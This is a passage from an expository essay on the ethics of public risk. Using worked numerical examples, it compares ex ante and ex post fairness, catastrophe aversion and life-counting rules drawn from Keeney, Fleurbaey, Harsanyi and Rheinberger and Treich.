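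Rüger bases his case against Frick on examples such as a version of Vaccine 3 that is certain to fail the 1,000 children with a particular gene. A computer fault has destroyed the record of who these children are, so each child's risk is again 0.1%. Frick therefore has to permit this vaccine, though he forbids it when the names are known. Rüger sees no moral difference between the two cases.

His harder case has 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. A villain will either shoot and kill the hostage in the weakest box or shoot at the other 25, who will be permanently disfigured by flying glass and left with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualists save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weakest one. Letting the villain kill that person then gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, compared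 with 9.52 if he shoots at the other 25, so ex ante contractualists must allow the killing.

This verdict depends on the number of hostages, even though the harm to any one person stays the same. With fewer than 20 others, each hostage does better if the villain spares the weakest box, but with more than 20, each does better if he shoots at it. Rüger regards this dependence on numbers as the adding-up of small harms that contractualists set out to avoid.

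Frick answers the vaccine case by arguing that a planner must justify a policy using the information they could reasonably have obtained. If identifying the vulnerable children would be extremely expensive, the planner can tell each child that the vaccine was very likely to help them. On this view, a planner who avoids a cheap test to keep the risks looking equal acts wrongly. The answer does not help with the opaque boxes, because nobody in that case can find out more.

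Another reply is to count only objective chances, as Bradley and Stefánsson do, and ignore probabilities that merely reflect ignorance. Ann has a real chance if her fate depends on a coin that is still to be tossed, but an undetected gene may have settled it years ago. Frick cannot use this reply, because he treats all probabilities as depending on what people know. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist. Relying on objective chances would also rule out much of ordinary risk regulation, because an estimate that each resident faces a one-in-a-million risk usually averages over differences in health that nobody has measured.

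The objection is therefore much stronger against equal risk estimates than against lotteries. If the planner draws a lot in public, no test could have revealed the result to Ann beforehand, and her chance is one half on any interpretation of chance. But if a planner assigns the same risk to everyone in a district, better data may show that their risks differ.

### The same score for one death or two

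The drawn lot, two coins and one coin all score 1.41, although they differ in how likely Ann and Bob are to die together. Any formula that uses only individual chances will ignore this difference. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) points out that, in Keeney's model in general, equity judged by each person's own survival probability is an ex ante criterion, however the deaths depend on one another. With 1,000 people who each face a one-in-a-thousand risk, the square-root score is about 999.5 whether a lot picks exactly one victim or a single accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone.

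An ex ante contractualist can defend this indifference. Ann's prospects are the same in all three cases, and so are Bob's, so neither has grounds to object to one coin over another. If people care whether their family or neighbours survive with them, that changes their prospects, and the planner should count it. But the contractualist denies that a double death is worse in any way that isn't worse for someone.

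The expected number of deaths is the same in all three cases, so adding Frick's concern for the total loss of life to individual claims gives a planner no reason to prefer one case over another. Those who disagree and prefer the drawn lot need a reason to object to the clustering of deaths itself.

### What the planner should do about Keeney's theorem

Supporters of the ex ante view avoid the conclusion of Keeney's theorem by rejecting its assumption that only the number of deaths counts. Their planner approves every transfer that equalises risk and keeps expected deaths the same, even if it makes a disaster more likely. With two people, the planner would rather give each a 50% chance of death than let one named person die for certain, whether separate coin flips decide their fates or a single flip kills both or neither. Among 1,000 people, a planner who maximises the sum of the square roots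 of their survival chances would rather accept a chance of just under two in a thousand that everyone dies than let one named person die for certain.

Catastrophe aversion can still break ties. The drawn lot, two coins and one coin have equal scores, so the planner may rank them by a concave utility function and choose the drawn lot. Keeney and Winkler went further in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, where they combined the fairness of the process, the fairness of the resulting deaths and the loss of life in a single utility model. *Ex ante equity in public risk* (1989) calls fairness before the event more controversial than fairness after it, and suggests refining its definition to allow for historical inequity.

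However, catastrophe aversion gives very little protection if it is only a tie-break. Suppose the only lot available is slightly biased, so that exactly one person dies, Ann with probability 0.51 or Bob with probability 0.49. This lot scores 1.41414, while tossing one coin for both scores 1.41421. The planner would have to choose the coin, and accept an even chance that both die, to remove a difference of two percentage points between their risks.

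## The case for equal outcomes, and why it favours a shared fate

The *ex post view* does distinguish between two coins and one, because it treats a chance of survival as only incomplete knowledge of who will live and who will die. On this view, it is unfair if one of Ann and Bob dies while the other lives, which cannot happen when a single toss decides both fates.

### Chances as incomplete knowledge

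The economist Marc Fleurbaey supports this view in *Assessing risky social situations* (2010) with an example about well-being in general. He compares two policies. One gives Ann and Bob 2 units of well-being each. The other tosses a coin to give one of them 4 and the other nothing. Each has an expected well-being of 2 under either policy, so neither minds which one the planner picks.

The planner, however, already knows that the toss will leave one person with 4 and the other with 0. The planner doesn't know who will get which, but that shouldn't matter to an impartial planner. Anyone who knew how the coin would land would see that the toss is better for one person and worse for the other. Fleurbaey concludes that Ann and Bob are indifferent only because they lack information. He would give priority to what the worse-off person would want if informed, which is the certain 2.

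Someone who believes in genuine chance can object that before the toss there is no fact about the result to be ignorant of. Fleurbaey replies that most practical risks come from ignorance of the facts, and that even with genuine chance, people know more after the event than before it.

He also argues from *dominance*, the principle that a planner should not prefer a policy that is certain to turn out worse. If an adviser shared the planner's view of final outcomes and knew how every uncertainty would be resolved, they would always advise against such a policy, so the planner can predict the advice without hearing it.

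The ex ante planner who adds up the square roots of survival chances can violate dominance. Among 1,000 people, letting two named people die scores 998, while drawing lots for three victims scores about 998.5, so the planner draws lots even though this is certain to kill one more person. In Fleurbaey's example, climate change will ruin either the high latitudes or the low ones. If nobody knows which, and everyone's expected well-being stays the same, an ex ante planner sees no harm in the change.

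Diamond's supporters can answer that death after a fair lottery is a better outcome than death by selection, so the lot isn't worse in every case. Fleurbaey doesn't refute this. He assumes that the well-being figures already include any value of a fair procedure, and leaves treating fair lotteries explicitly to later research. His argument is therefore strongest for comparing policies whose procedures are equally fair, such as drawn lot, two coins and one coin.

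### An equal outcome that is just as good

Fleurbaey scores an unequal outcome by its *equally distributed equivalent*, a measure that goes back to Kolm (1968) and Atkinson (1970). This is the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. One way to calculate it is to apply a concave function φ to each person's well-being, average the results, and then reverse φ:

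*e* = φ⁻¹((φ(*u*₁) + φ(*u*₂) + … + φ(*u*ₙ))/*n*)

Here *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the final well-being levels of *n* people. Suppose Ann has 1, Bob has 0, and φ is the square root. The average of their square roots is 1/2, and squaring that gives *e* = 1/4. The planner therefore considers this outcome as good as both having 1/4, even though their average well-being is 1/2. To score a policy, the planner averages *e* over its possible outcomes.

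Fleurbaey derives this method from three conditions. The first is dominance. The second is that if everyone will end up equally well off whatever happens, the planner should follow their shared expected well-being, because the group is then like one person taking a risk. The third is that when there is no risk, the planner should prefer whatever makes everyone better off.

The proof replaces each possible outcome of a policy with its equal equivalent. By dominance, this does not change how good the policy is, except by margins that can be made as small as we like. Everyone now faces the same gamble, so by the second condition the planner must rank policies by the expected value of *e*. The conditions do not determine how much the planner dislikes inequality, and a utilitarian, for whom *e* is average well-being, also satisfies them.

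### Why a shared fate scores highest

Let life be worth 1 and death 0, and let φ be the square root function. If a share *s* of the population survives, the average square root of well-being is *s*, so *e* is *s*². The table compares the resulting scores with the ex ante square-root score and the score from an *additive prioritarian* rule, which takes the expected sum of the square roots of people's final well-being.

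| Case | Ex ante score | Additive prioritarian score | Expected equal equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named victim | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Drawn lot | 1.41 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Two coins | 1.41 | 1 | 0.375 |
| One coin | 1.41 | 1 | 0.5 |

With two coins, there is a one-in-four chance that both people live, which scores 1, and a one-in-two chance that exactly one lives, which scores 0.25. The expected score is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. With one coin, the outcome is always equal, and there is a one-in-two chance that both live, so the expected score is 0.5.

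The first death lowers the score by 0.75 and the second by 0.25, because the first death also creates the inequality that the second removes. The same holds in larger groups and for any strictly concave φ. The average of φ falls in a straight line as deaths rise, and applying the inverse of φ turns that line into a convex curve. A planner who dislikes unequal outcomes therefore has the risk-prone utility function in Keeney's theorem. This planner favours equalising transfers when deaths are independent and opposes catastrophe aversion when they are not.

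For a planner who dislikes inequality, no arrangement with the same expected deaths is better than a common fate. Such a planner never scores an outcome above its average well-being, which is the share of people who survive. The expected score therefore cannot exceed the expected share of survivors, and it equals that share when everyone lives or dies together.

Fleurbaey reaches the same ranking by considering a hazard that threatens two people in a larger population, each of whom would die with probability 1/2 if it struck. He thinks it most important to prevent the version that is sure to kill exactly one of them, then the version in which their deaths are independent, and last the version that kills both or neither. He considers a hazard that is certain to kill less acceptable than one with a good chance of killing nobody, and the all-or-none version is the least likely to kill anyone.

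He calls catastrophe avoidance an illusion. He suggests that people find it attractive because they worry that a disaster in one generation could prevent later generations from existing. His model already covers everyone affected, including future people, so there is no further loss of this kind to consider. This argument works only if the planner does count future people and any harm to survivors.

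### Adding up well-being without reversing φ

Although the additive prioritarian rule also uses a concave function, it gives all four cases the same score because each death lowers the sum by the same amount, φ(1) − φ(0), regardless of who else dies. When people are alike and the only outcomes are life and death, the rule therefore reduces to minimising expected deaths.

If well-being can take other values, Fleurbaey thinks the rule is too cautious. Suppose Ann and Bob can either share a coin toss that gives them 4 each or 0 each, or take 1.5 each for certain. Both prefer the toss, which has an expected value of 2 for each of them and leaves them equal either way. But if φ is the square root, its expected value is 1 for the toss and about 1.22 for the certain option, so the additive planner overrules them. Applying the inverse of φ within each outcome, before averaging over the outcomes,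 avoids this.

The rule also gives different results from counting expected deaths when people differ in more than whether they survive. *Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) compares the value of reducing risk under utilitarianism and prioritarianism for people of different ages, incomes and lifetime risks.

Adler and colleagues classify a wider set of rules by whether they favour risk equity and whether they are averse to catastrophes. Some of these rules sum everyone's well-being, transformed or not, and apply a further function *h* to the total before averaging over possible outcomes. The table shows their results for people of equal wealth.

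| Planner's rule | Prefers equal risks | Averse to catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No | No |
| Additive prioritarian, applied to outcomes | No | No |
| Prioritarian, applied to each person's expected well-being | Yes | No |
| Cost-benefit analysis using what each person would pay | Yes | No |
| Sum of well-being with a convex *h* | Yes, if deaths are independent | No |
| Sum of well-being with a concave *h* | No | Yes |

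Cost-benefit analysis prefers equal risks here because people at higher risk will pay more for each reduction. Fleurbaey's rule belongs in the row for a convex *h* because, for a prioritarian, *h* is the inverse of φ. None of the rules in the table satisfies both aims.

With a curved *h*, the value of saving one person depends on who else dies. In an example from Adler and colleagues, Joe will die unless the planner helps him. With a logarithmic *h*, which is concave, saving him is worth about 0.072 if two others also die and 0.046 if they live. Under Fleurbaey's rule, saving him is instead worth more if the others live. With three people and square-root φ, it raises the score by 1/9 if the others die and by 5/9 if they live. Suppose a planner has one rescue team, which could save one person in either of two groups of three. Under Fleurbaey's rule, the planner would send it to the group where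 only one person is in danger rather than the group where all three will die without help.

That choice is hard to defend to the three people. Each would prefer a one-in-three chance of rescue to certain death, and the rescue would cause the same number of deaths elsewhere.

### When the two kinds of fairness agree

The ex ante and ex post views conflict less often when the only outcomes are life and death. Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, begin with two people facing independent risks and classify the ways of judging their prospects before and after the event. They find more ways to respect both kinds of objective than Harsanyi's theorem allows when well-being can take any value. They also extend their results to larger groups and dependent risks, and study how best to allocate reductions in risk.

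The square-root score shows how this can happen. If Ann survives with probability *a* and Bob independently with probability *b*, the expected equal equivalent is (*a* + *b* + 2*ab*)/4. Raising either person's chance of survival raises the score, so the planner never overrules a preference that Ann and Bob share. Equalising their chances also raises the score, as it does for any risk-prone planner when deaths are independent.

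This agreement depends on Ann's and Bob's deaths being independent. The formula uses only their separate chances, which don't determine the score when the deaths are linked.

### Overruling what everyone wants

Suppose the planner can either draw lots to decide whether Ann or Bob survives, or expose both to a single hazard with a 30% chance that both survive and a 70% chance that both die. Ann and Bob would each choose the lottery, which gives them a 50% chance of survival. But the square-root planner scores the lottery at 0.25 and the shared hazard at 0.3, and so chooses the hazard, which raises expected deaths from 1 to 1.4.

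Fleurbaey replies that Ann and Bob agree only because neither knows who would lose the lottery. The loser would have nothing to fear from the shared hazard and might survive it. This reply is weaker here than in his example with 2 units each, where the equal policy was certain to make the worse-off person better off without reducing the total. The shared hazard probably won't save the lottery's loser and will probably kill its winner. Neither option dominates, since the hazard is worse than the lottery if both die and better if both live. The planner's choice depends entirely on how much more the first death counts than the second.

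Ann and Bob could also say that they accepted the lottery knowing one of them would lose. An ex ante contractualist would see no grounds for complaint. To overrule them, the planner has to judge the inequality bad enough to outweigh a 20-percentage-point increase in each person's chance of survival.

### The death of everyone as an equal outcome

If only equality mattered, the death of everyone would be better than the death of some. Philosophers call this the *levelling-down objection*. The usual reply is to combine concern for equality with concern for total deaths, and the square-root score already does this. It can be written as

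*s*² = *s* − *s*(1 − *s*)

The first term is the share of people alive, and the second is the variance of well-being across people, a measure of inequality. A planner can change the weight on inequality by multiplying the second term by a number *w*. With *w* = 2, a single survivor in a group of ten gives a score of −0.08, compared with 0 if all ten die, so the planner would prefer that all ten die. Any *w* of 1 or less avoids this result. Fleurbaey's third condition also stops a planner from scoring the certain death of everyone above the certain death of some.

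The problem remains when everyone's death is likely but not certain. If 500 of 1,000 people are certain to die, the square-root score is 0.25. The planner would prefer a 74% chance that all 1,000 die, which scores 0.26 but has 740 expected deaths. Fleurbaey also considers the *ex post leximin* rule, which gives priority to the worst-off person in each outcome. A planner following this rule would prefer a 99.9% chance that all 1,000 die to the certain death of one person, because one certain death leaves the worst-off person with 0.

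Giving less weight to inequality weakens these results. With *w* = 0.1, the named victim and the drawn lot each score 0.475, two coins score 0.4875 and one coin scores 0.5. The planner still prefers a shared fate, but would accept at most a 52.5% chance of losing both Ann and Bob to avoid one certain death. For any positive *w*, the score is convex in the number of deaths, so concern for total deaths can weaken the preference for a shared fate but cannot reverse it.

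In *Evaluating risky prospects*, Bovens (2015) takes a more flexible approach, which he calls the distribution view. He identifies four kinds of concern about distribution, and the policy analyst ranks options by the ones that fit the context. His example is food safety. The analyst can care about equal outcomes in one setting and not in another, but has to justify the choice each time.

Another option is to average the ex ante and ex post scores. With equal weights, and the ex ante score divided by the number of people, the named victim scores 0.375, the drawn lot 0.479, two coins 0.541 and one coin 0.604. This planner prefers drawing lots to condemning Ann, whereas Fleurbaey's planner is indifferent unless the well-being figures include the value of a fair lot. Fleurbaey rejects such mixtures because they add together the drawbacks of both approaches. But mixing can also reduce a drawback,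 since a planner using equal weights no longer draws lots for three victims among 1,000 people to avoid condemning two.

### Who belongs to the population

The score also depends on how many people the planner counts. In the HSA's example, one accident would kill all 120 neighbours and another, ten times as likely, would kill 12 of them. If the planner counts only the neighbours, the smaller accident leaves 90% of them alive and lowers the score from 1 to 0.81, while the larger lowers it to 0. Multiplied by probability, the loss is 1.9 in a million for the smaller accident and 1 in a million for the larger. The planner would therefore prefer the risk of the larger accident unless its probability almost doubled.

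If the same 120 people live in a town of 120,000 and the planner counts everyone in it, the planner still prefers the larger accident but would accept an increase of only about 0.05% in its probability. The town does not share the fate of the 120 who die, because almost everyone else survives. Yet nothing has changed for the 120 neighbours, and nobody else in the town is at risk.

Fleurbaey treats this as the most serious challenge to his approach. If the planner counts everyone who has ever lived, the well-being of the dead can affect decisions about future risks. If the planner leaves the dead out, the ranking of policies can change as people die.

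One remedy would be to let people who share a risk decide for themselves when nobody else is affected. Fleurbaey shows that this is incompatible with any dislike of inequality. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have 2 for certain. Ann would rather toss a coin for 4.01 or 0.01, because her expected value rises to 2.01, and Bob keeps 2 either way. Both would rather have the certain 2 than share a toss that gives each of them 2.99 or 0.99, because its expected value is only 1.99. The planner must therefore rank Ann's toss above the shared toss. But with square-root φ, the shared toss is better on heads (2.99 against about 2.92) and on tails (0.99 against about 0.57), so dominance requires the opposite ranking. A planner who accepts both principles can use only a weighted sum of expected well-being, which gives no weight to inequality.

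He replies that it is reasonable to care about inequality with past generations. Under some of his rules, future people can take any risk that is certain to leave them better off than their ancestors. The planner objects only when bad luck could leave them worse off. He compares this to sustainability.

*Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that if the well-being of the dead must not matter, the rule for evaluating social risks must be either utilitarian or of a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if individual well-being stays within certain limits. Multiplication can make other people irrelevant. Under Keeney's function that halves the score with each death, for example, adding someone who is certain to live leaves every score the same, and adding someone who is certain to die halves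 them all, so neither changes the ranking.

With that function, the size of the town no longer affects the choice between the HSA's two accidents. But 12 deaths already bring the score almost to zero, so the planner would choose to risk the accident that kills 120 people unless it was almost as likely as the one that kills 12.

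## Whether many deaths at once are worse than the same number apart

Suppose one accident would kill all 120 people in a neighbourhood, and a more likely accident would kill 12 of them, so that the expected number of deaths is the same. A planner who dislikes unequal outcomes would prefer to risk the first, since either everyone would die or no one would. If deaths that happen together are worse than the same number apart, the planner should prefer to risk the second. If only expected deaths count, the two risks are equally bad.

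### What disappears when everyone dies

A village of 120 people can recover from losing 12 of them. The survivors can bury the dead, bring up the orphans and keep the school open. If all 120 die, the village is lost too, along with anything that needed living members, such as a dialect or a family line. On this argument, harm grows faster than the number of deaths.

The US President and Vice President travel separately for a similar reason. Rheinberger and Treich describe this as a precaution against a "decapitation strike", which would remove both leaders at once. The country needs one of them alive, so the second death does far more damage than the first. Very large disasters can also destroy the institutions that would normally limit the damage. Rheinberger and Treich doubt that the legal system could still function after a major asteroid impact, or that the Maldives could buy enough insurance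 to cover the loss of its land to the sea.

The other main argument that many deaths at once are worse is an analogy with insurance. A household insures its home because losing everything would hurt it more than a hundred times as much as losing 1% of what it owns. Climate economists often treat a whole society as one such household, a *representative agent* who consumes society's total output and dislikes risks to it. Rheinberger and Treich observe that these economists therefore presume society should be catastrophe-averse in the same way.

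The analogy is weaker for deaths than for money. Each successive loss hurts a household more because it has less money left. But when 100 people die, the hundredth victim loses no more than the first. The survivors may be less able to cope, and a planner has reason to count that harm to them, but it doesn't make the deaths themselves worse.

The argument from communities has a different weakness, because the harm depends on who dies as well as how many. If 120 people die in one village, the village ends, but 120 deaths scattered across a large city end no community. A utility function over the number of deaths gives both cases the same value. Keeney's model with a separate score for the indirect impact of deaths on society fits this argument better.

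### How a concave utility ranks the cases

The usual way to express the view that deaths together are worse than the same number apart is a concave utility function, such as minus the square of the number of deaths. The named victim and the drawn lot then each have an expected utility of −1, two coins have −1.5, and one coin has −2.

The planner therefore prefers condemning Ann to giving her and Bob each an independent 50% risk of death, and may do so even if the alternative saves lives on average. If Ann and Bob each faced an independent 40% risk instead, expected deaths would fall from 1 to 0.8, but the score would be −1.12, worse than the −1 for condemning Ann. The planner would choose the separate risks only if each were below about 37%.

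The function has much larger effects when deaths are not independent. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, compares three risks that each carry one expected death among 1,000 people. In the first, each person has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. In the second, there is a 10% chance that everyone faces a 1% risk of death, and otherwise no one faces any risk. A new drug might pose this kind of risk if there is a 10% chance that it causes cancer in one user in a hundred. In the third, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies.

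| Risk to 1,000 people | Chance that nobody dies | Score with minus the square of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A separate 1/1,000 chance for each person | 0.368 | −2 |
| A 1/10 chance that each person faces a 1/100 risk | 0.900 | −11 |
| A 1/1,000 chance that all die | 0.999 | −1,000 |

To avoid the third risk, the planner would let 31 people die for certain.

Rheinberger and Treich take an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), who compares a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die with the certain death of 200. Both have 200 expected deaths, but Sunstein would give priority to the first risk, because he thinks losing 200 million people is much more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200. If harm is the number of deaths raised to a power, any power above 1 gives this ranking. With a power of 1.1, the one-in-a-million risk is about four times as bad as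 the certain deaths, and with a power of 2 it is a million times as bad. The ranking alone therefore does little to determine how many extra deaths a planner should accept to prevent the larger disaster.

Linnerooth-Buyer also distinguishes two attitudes that the word "catastrophe" conflates. One is an aversion to large numbers of deaths. The other is an aversion to a single event deciding everybody's fate, when people would rather each "spin their own wheel". The drawn lot shows that the two can conflict, because one toss decides for both Ann and Bob but can never kill them both. Someone who dislikes large death tolls prefers the drawn lot to two coins, while someone who wants each person's fate decided separately prefers two coins. Linnerooth-Buyer finds the second attitude easier to defend ethically, since it doesn't imply that a life is worth more when others are lost with it. A function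 of the number of deaths can represent only the aversion to large death tolls.

### Catastrophe aversion and later generations

A concave utility also affects how much weight a planner gives to the future. Economists usually discount the well-being of later generations, often by 1 to 5% a year, and critics object that nobody should count for less because of when they were born. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal defended discounting in the 1970s. They argued that if the world may end at any time, a planner who treats everyone equally will still discount by the chance that it ends, because later people may never exist. But the chance would have to be implausibly high to justify these rates, since at 5% a year the world would be more likely than not to end within 14 years.

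Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, show that catastrophe aversion can produce a substantial discount rate even when that chance is tiny. In their model, what varies is how many generations ever live, so the catastrophe is an early end to the world. Their planner maximises expected utility and satisfies three conditions:

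- When risks are independent, the planner respects what everyone prefers.
- The well-being of people who have already died does not affect the choice.
- Exchanging the fortunes of two generations makes no difference.

These conditions leave two possible utility functions. One is the plain sum of each generation's well-being. The other is

*U* = (1/ε) × [1 − (1 − ε*u*₁)(1 − ε*u*₂)(1 − ε*u*₃)…]

where *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the generations' levels of well-being, and a generation that never exists has 0. The number ε measures the planner's attitude to catastrophe. If it is positive, the planner avoids catastrophes, and if it is negative, the planner prefers to equalise independent risks.

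Suppose two generations each have well-being 1 if they live, and ε is 0.5. One generation then scores 1 and two score 1.5, so the second adds less than the first. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the second generation never exists. A small gain to the first generation has full weight if that generation is the only one and half weight if both exist, so its average weight is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. The same gain to the second generation can occur only if both exist, so its average weight is 0.45. The planner therefore gives the second generation 18% less weight, although the chance that it never exists is only 10% and the formula is symmetric between them.

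With an endless series of possible generations, all at the same well-being *u*, Bommier and Zuber find that the discount rate per period is

ρ = *p* + (1 − *p*)ε*u*

where *p* is the chance in each period that the world ends. If *p* is 0.1% and ε*u* is 2%, the rate is about 2.1%. As *p* falls towards zero, the rate falls only to 2%, because a less likely end would cut off a longer expected future, and the two effects offset each other. If ε is zero, only Dasgupta and Heal's *p* remains, and a planner with negative ε discounts by less than *p*.

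Bommier and Zuber explain the extra discounting by the outcome their planner most wants to avoid, in which few people ever live and those few have given up most of their resources for successors who never exist. They acknowledge a drawback of this attitude, which is that the planner would rather sacrifice the last generation for certain than give the last two generations an even chance of existing. This is the same choice as the one between the named victim and the single coin toss, with generations in place of Ann and Bob.

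Their result shows that discounting need not come from bias towards people alive now, but it doesn't justify any particular rate, because the three conditions don't fix ε, and a larger ε gives a higher rate. The result also assumes that the planner cannot affect the chance of the world ending. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, drop that assumption and let the risk of collapse depend on a pollutant. Méjean et al., in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, cite related work from 2015 showing that in that case the planner's aversion to risk greatly affects how much pollution control is appropriate. The discount rate alone therefore doesn't settle how much a catastrophe-averse planner should spend on prevention.

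### Saving as many lives as possible

For the opposing position, Linnerooth-Buyer quotes a 1988 paper by the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, who thought the stronger argument was that social decision makers have a moral obligation "to save as many lives as possible". They concluded that planners should be risk-neutral, meaning that each additional death should count the same. The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi (1990) also recommended judging safety policy by lives saved, because they thought public officials overreact to rare, conspicuous disasters and do too little about ordinary causes of death.

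The argument is strongest when resources are limited. Suppose nine people will certainly die unless the planner helps them, and there is a separate 1% chance that an accident will kill 100 others. The planner can remove only one of the threats. If utility is minus the square of the number of deaths, leaving the nine to die has an expected utility of −81, and leaving the accident possible has an expected utility of −100. The planner therefore prevents the accident, which saves one life on average, and lets the nine die.

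Deaths elsewhere can also reverse the choice. If two unrelated people are certain to die, the scores become −121 for abandoning the nine and −108 for leaving the accident possible, so the planner now saves the nine, even though neither threat has changed. Rheinberger and Treich report that many scholars object to such rules because the fate of people a policy doesn't affect can decide whether the planner adopts it.

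Someone who favours disaster aversion could reply that the planner should square the deaths in each accident separately and ignore the national total, but the planner would then need a rule for what counts as one accident. Linnerooth-Buyer asks whether deaths form a disaster because they occur close together, because they share a cause or because people suffer them collectively. The answers differ for a car crash and an asbestos exposure, and a planner who relies on these distinctions is no longer judging policies by the number of deaths.

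A concave function of total deaths avoids the problem only if each death does a fixed percentage more harm than the one before. Bommier and Zuber's formula has this form when every generation is equally well off. If each death does 1% more harm than the last, the planner saves the nine, whatever happens elsewhere. The drawback is that harm compounds, so the planner would accept 310 certain deaths to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 deaths. That is ten times as many as a planner who squares the number of deaths would accept.

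Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, give a different argument against raising the number of deaths to a power. They argue that no function of the number of deaths adequately measures an accident's impact on society, partly because accidents can signal future trouble. For example, one death at a new kind of plant may reveal a fault in every plant of that kind, while a bus crash that kills 30 may reveal nothing new. This undermines the assumption that a large accident is always more serious than many small ones. It doesn't show that planners should consider only expected deaths, because counting only immediate deaths would also miss the signal. But if the signal matters because it predicts further deaths, planners can include those deaths in the total.

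The same reply applies to much of the case for catastrophe aversion. If a disaster closes hospitals or courts and more people die as a result, those deaths belong in the expected death toll. The reply doesn't cover harms other than death, such as the loss of a dialect, or the claim that clustering is bad in itself.

### Harsanyi's argument for a straight line

John Harsanyi's theorem supports linear utility without appealing to a duty to save lives. The drawn lot and the one coin give Ann the same chance of dying, and Bob too, so if they care only about their own survival, neither minds which the planner chooses. If society must be indifferent whenever every individual is, the two cases must have the same expected utility:

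*u*(1) = ½*u*(0) + ½*u*(2), so *u*(0) + *u*(2) = 2*u*(1)

The second death must therefore lower utility by as much as the first. If *k* other people are certain to die in both cases, the same reasoning gives *u*(*k*) + *u*(*k*+2) = 2*u*(*k*+1), so utility must fall linearly with the number of deaths.

Harsanyi also described a planner's choice as the one people would make behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing who they would turn out to be. Someone who is equally likely to be Ann or Bob has a one-half chance of dying in all four cases, including the one with a named victim, and so has no reason to rank one above another.

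The argument needs four premises. The planner maximises expected utility, utility depends only on the number of deaths, society is indifferent whenever every individual is, and each person cares only about their own survival. Diamond rejects the first premise because he thinks a fair lottery should count for more than the average of its outcomes. He can therefore accept that the drawn lot and the one coin are equally good, but deny that condemning Ann is just as good. Fleurbaey keeps expected utility and rejects the third premise, arguing that Ann and Bob are indifferent only because they don't know who will lose.

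Catastrophe-averse planners must also reject the third premise, but they prefer the drawn lot, whereas Fleurbaey prefers the one coin. Bommier and Zuber set out this position most clearly. They require the planner to follow individual preferences only when risks are independent, which leaves the planner free to judge how risks combine. Neither the drawn lot nor the one coin involves independent risks, so the planner may rank them even though Ann and Bob are indifferent. If the planner had to follow unanimous preferences for every kind of risk, the only criterion left would be the plain sum of well-being.

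A planner who breaks the tie in favour of the drawn lot has to explain whom this helps. Suppose Ann and Bob have a young daughter, who would be orphaned if both died. She prefers the drawn lot, so the three people affected are no longer all indifferent, and the planner can favour it without giving up Harsanyi's third premise. But if nobody else has a stake in whether Ann and Bob die together, aversion to a double death protects no one and rests on an impersonal value, such as the survival of a culture whether or not anyone is left to enjoy it. Some people hold such values, but they are much harder to justify to Ann and Bob than concern for an actual child at risk.

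The fourth premise can fail in the opposite direction. Rheinberger and Treich quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling (1968), in which a family of four must fly and one of four aircraft is defective, though nobody knows which. Each person has a one-in-four chance of dying however the family splits up. If they take separate planes, exactly one will die and the others will grieve. If they fly together, they have a three-in-four chance of all surviving and almost no chance that some will be left to grieve for the others. Schelling thought society should encourage them to share a plane.

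Suppose a family of four wants to fly together, and one of the four available planes will crash and kill everyone aboard, but no one knows which. Flying separately means one certain death, and flying together means a one-in-four chance of four deaths. A planner who scores outcomes as minus the square of deaths gives separate planes an expected score of −1 and a shared plane −4, and so would split up the family against its wishes. A planner who counts expected deaths scores both at −1 and can let the family decide. This is an advantage of linear utility, but it disappears if the family's preferred option carries even slightly more expected deaths.

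Linnerooth-Buyer uses the fourth premise to argue against economists who favour counting lives. Cost-benefit analysis values safety by what people would pay for it, so it supports a lives-saved rule only if people mainly want to maximise their odds of survival. Zeckhauser and Viscusi attribute departures from that aim to the limits of human rationality. A. Myrick Freeman and Paul Portney (1989) reply that the public cares about more than the statistical size of a risk, and that economists may be dismissing sensible responses as irrational.

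Lichtenstein, Gregory and colleagues (1990) argue in *When lives are in your hands* that, on some questions, a planner should go against the wishes of affected people who disagree with the planner's analysis. Someone who defends life-counting as a moral duty can accept this, but someone who relies on Harsanyi cannot easily do so, because his argument rests on respect for what people want. If Ann and Bob both cared about avoiding a double death, Harsanyi's third premise, extended from indifference to shared preferences, would imply that the planner should favour the drawn lot.

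### What Rheinberger and Treich conclude

Rheinberger and Treich conclude that it isn't clear whether society should be catastrophe-averse, and their two flight examples help explain why. Most people can see the sense in putting the President and Vice President on separate flights and in letting a family fly together, but no single function of the number of deaths can justify both. The cases differ because the survivors would lose their government in the first and their relatives in the second.

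Rheinberger and Treich's comparison of welfare functions gives a second reason for doubt. The rules that respond to clustering can overrule unanimous preferences and place no value on equal chances, and Rheinberger and Treich leave readers to decide whether they can accept these drawbacks. They also point out that widely used models of climate policy such as DICE and FUND rest on utilitarian welfare functions, which give no extra weight to deaths that occur together.

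Catastrophe aversion alone would not determine a safety budget either. Rheinberger and Treich model a society that can spend money to reduce the harm each victim suffers. A catastrophe-averse planner spends more than a utilitarian because the spending does the most good when there are many victims, the outcomes the planner weights most heavily. But if the same expected harm becomes more catastrophic, the planner doesn't necessarily spend more. That depends on how the curvature of the planner's function changes as losses grow, which can't be inferred from the intuition that a disaster is worse than the sum of its deaths.

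## The case for measuring fairness and deaths separately

Several decision analysts concluded that planners were wrong to use one function of the number of deaths to represent both catastrophe aversion and fairness. They recommended scoring how fairly risk is shared separately from the death toll.

### What survives Broome's objection

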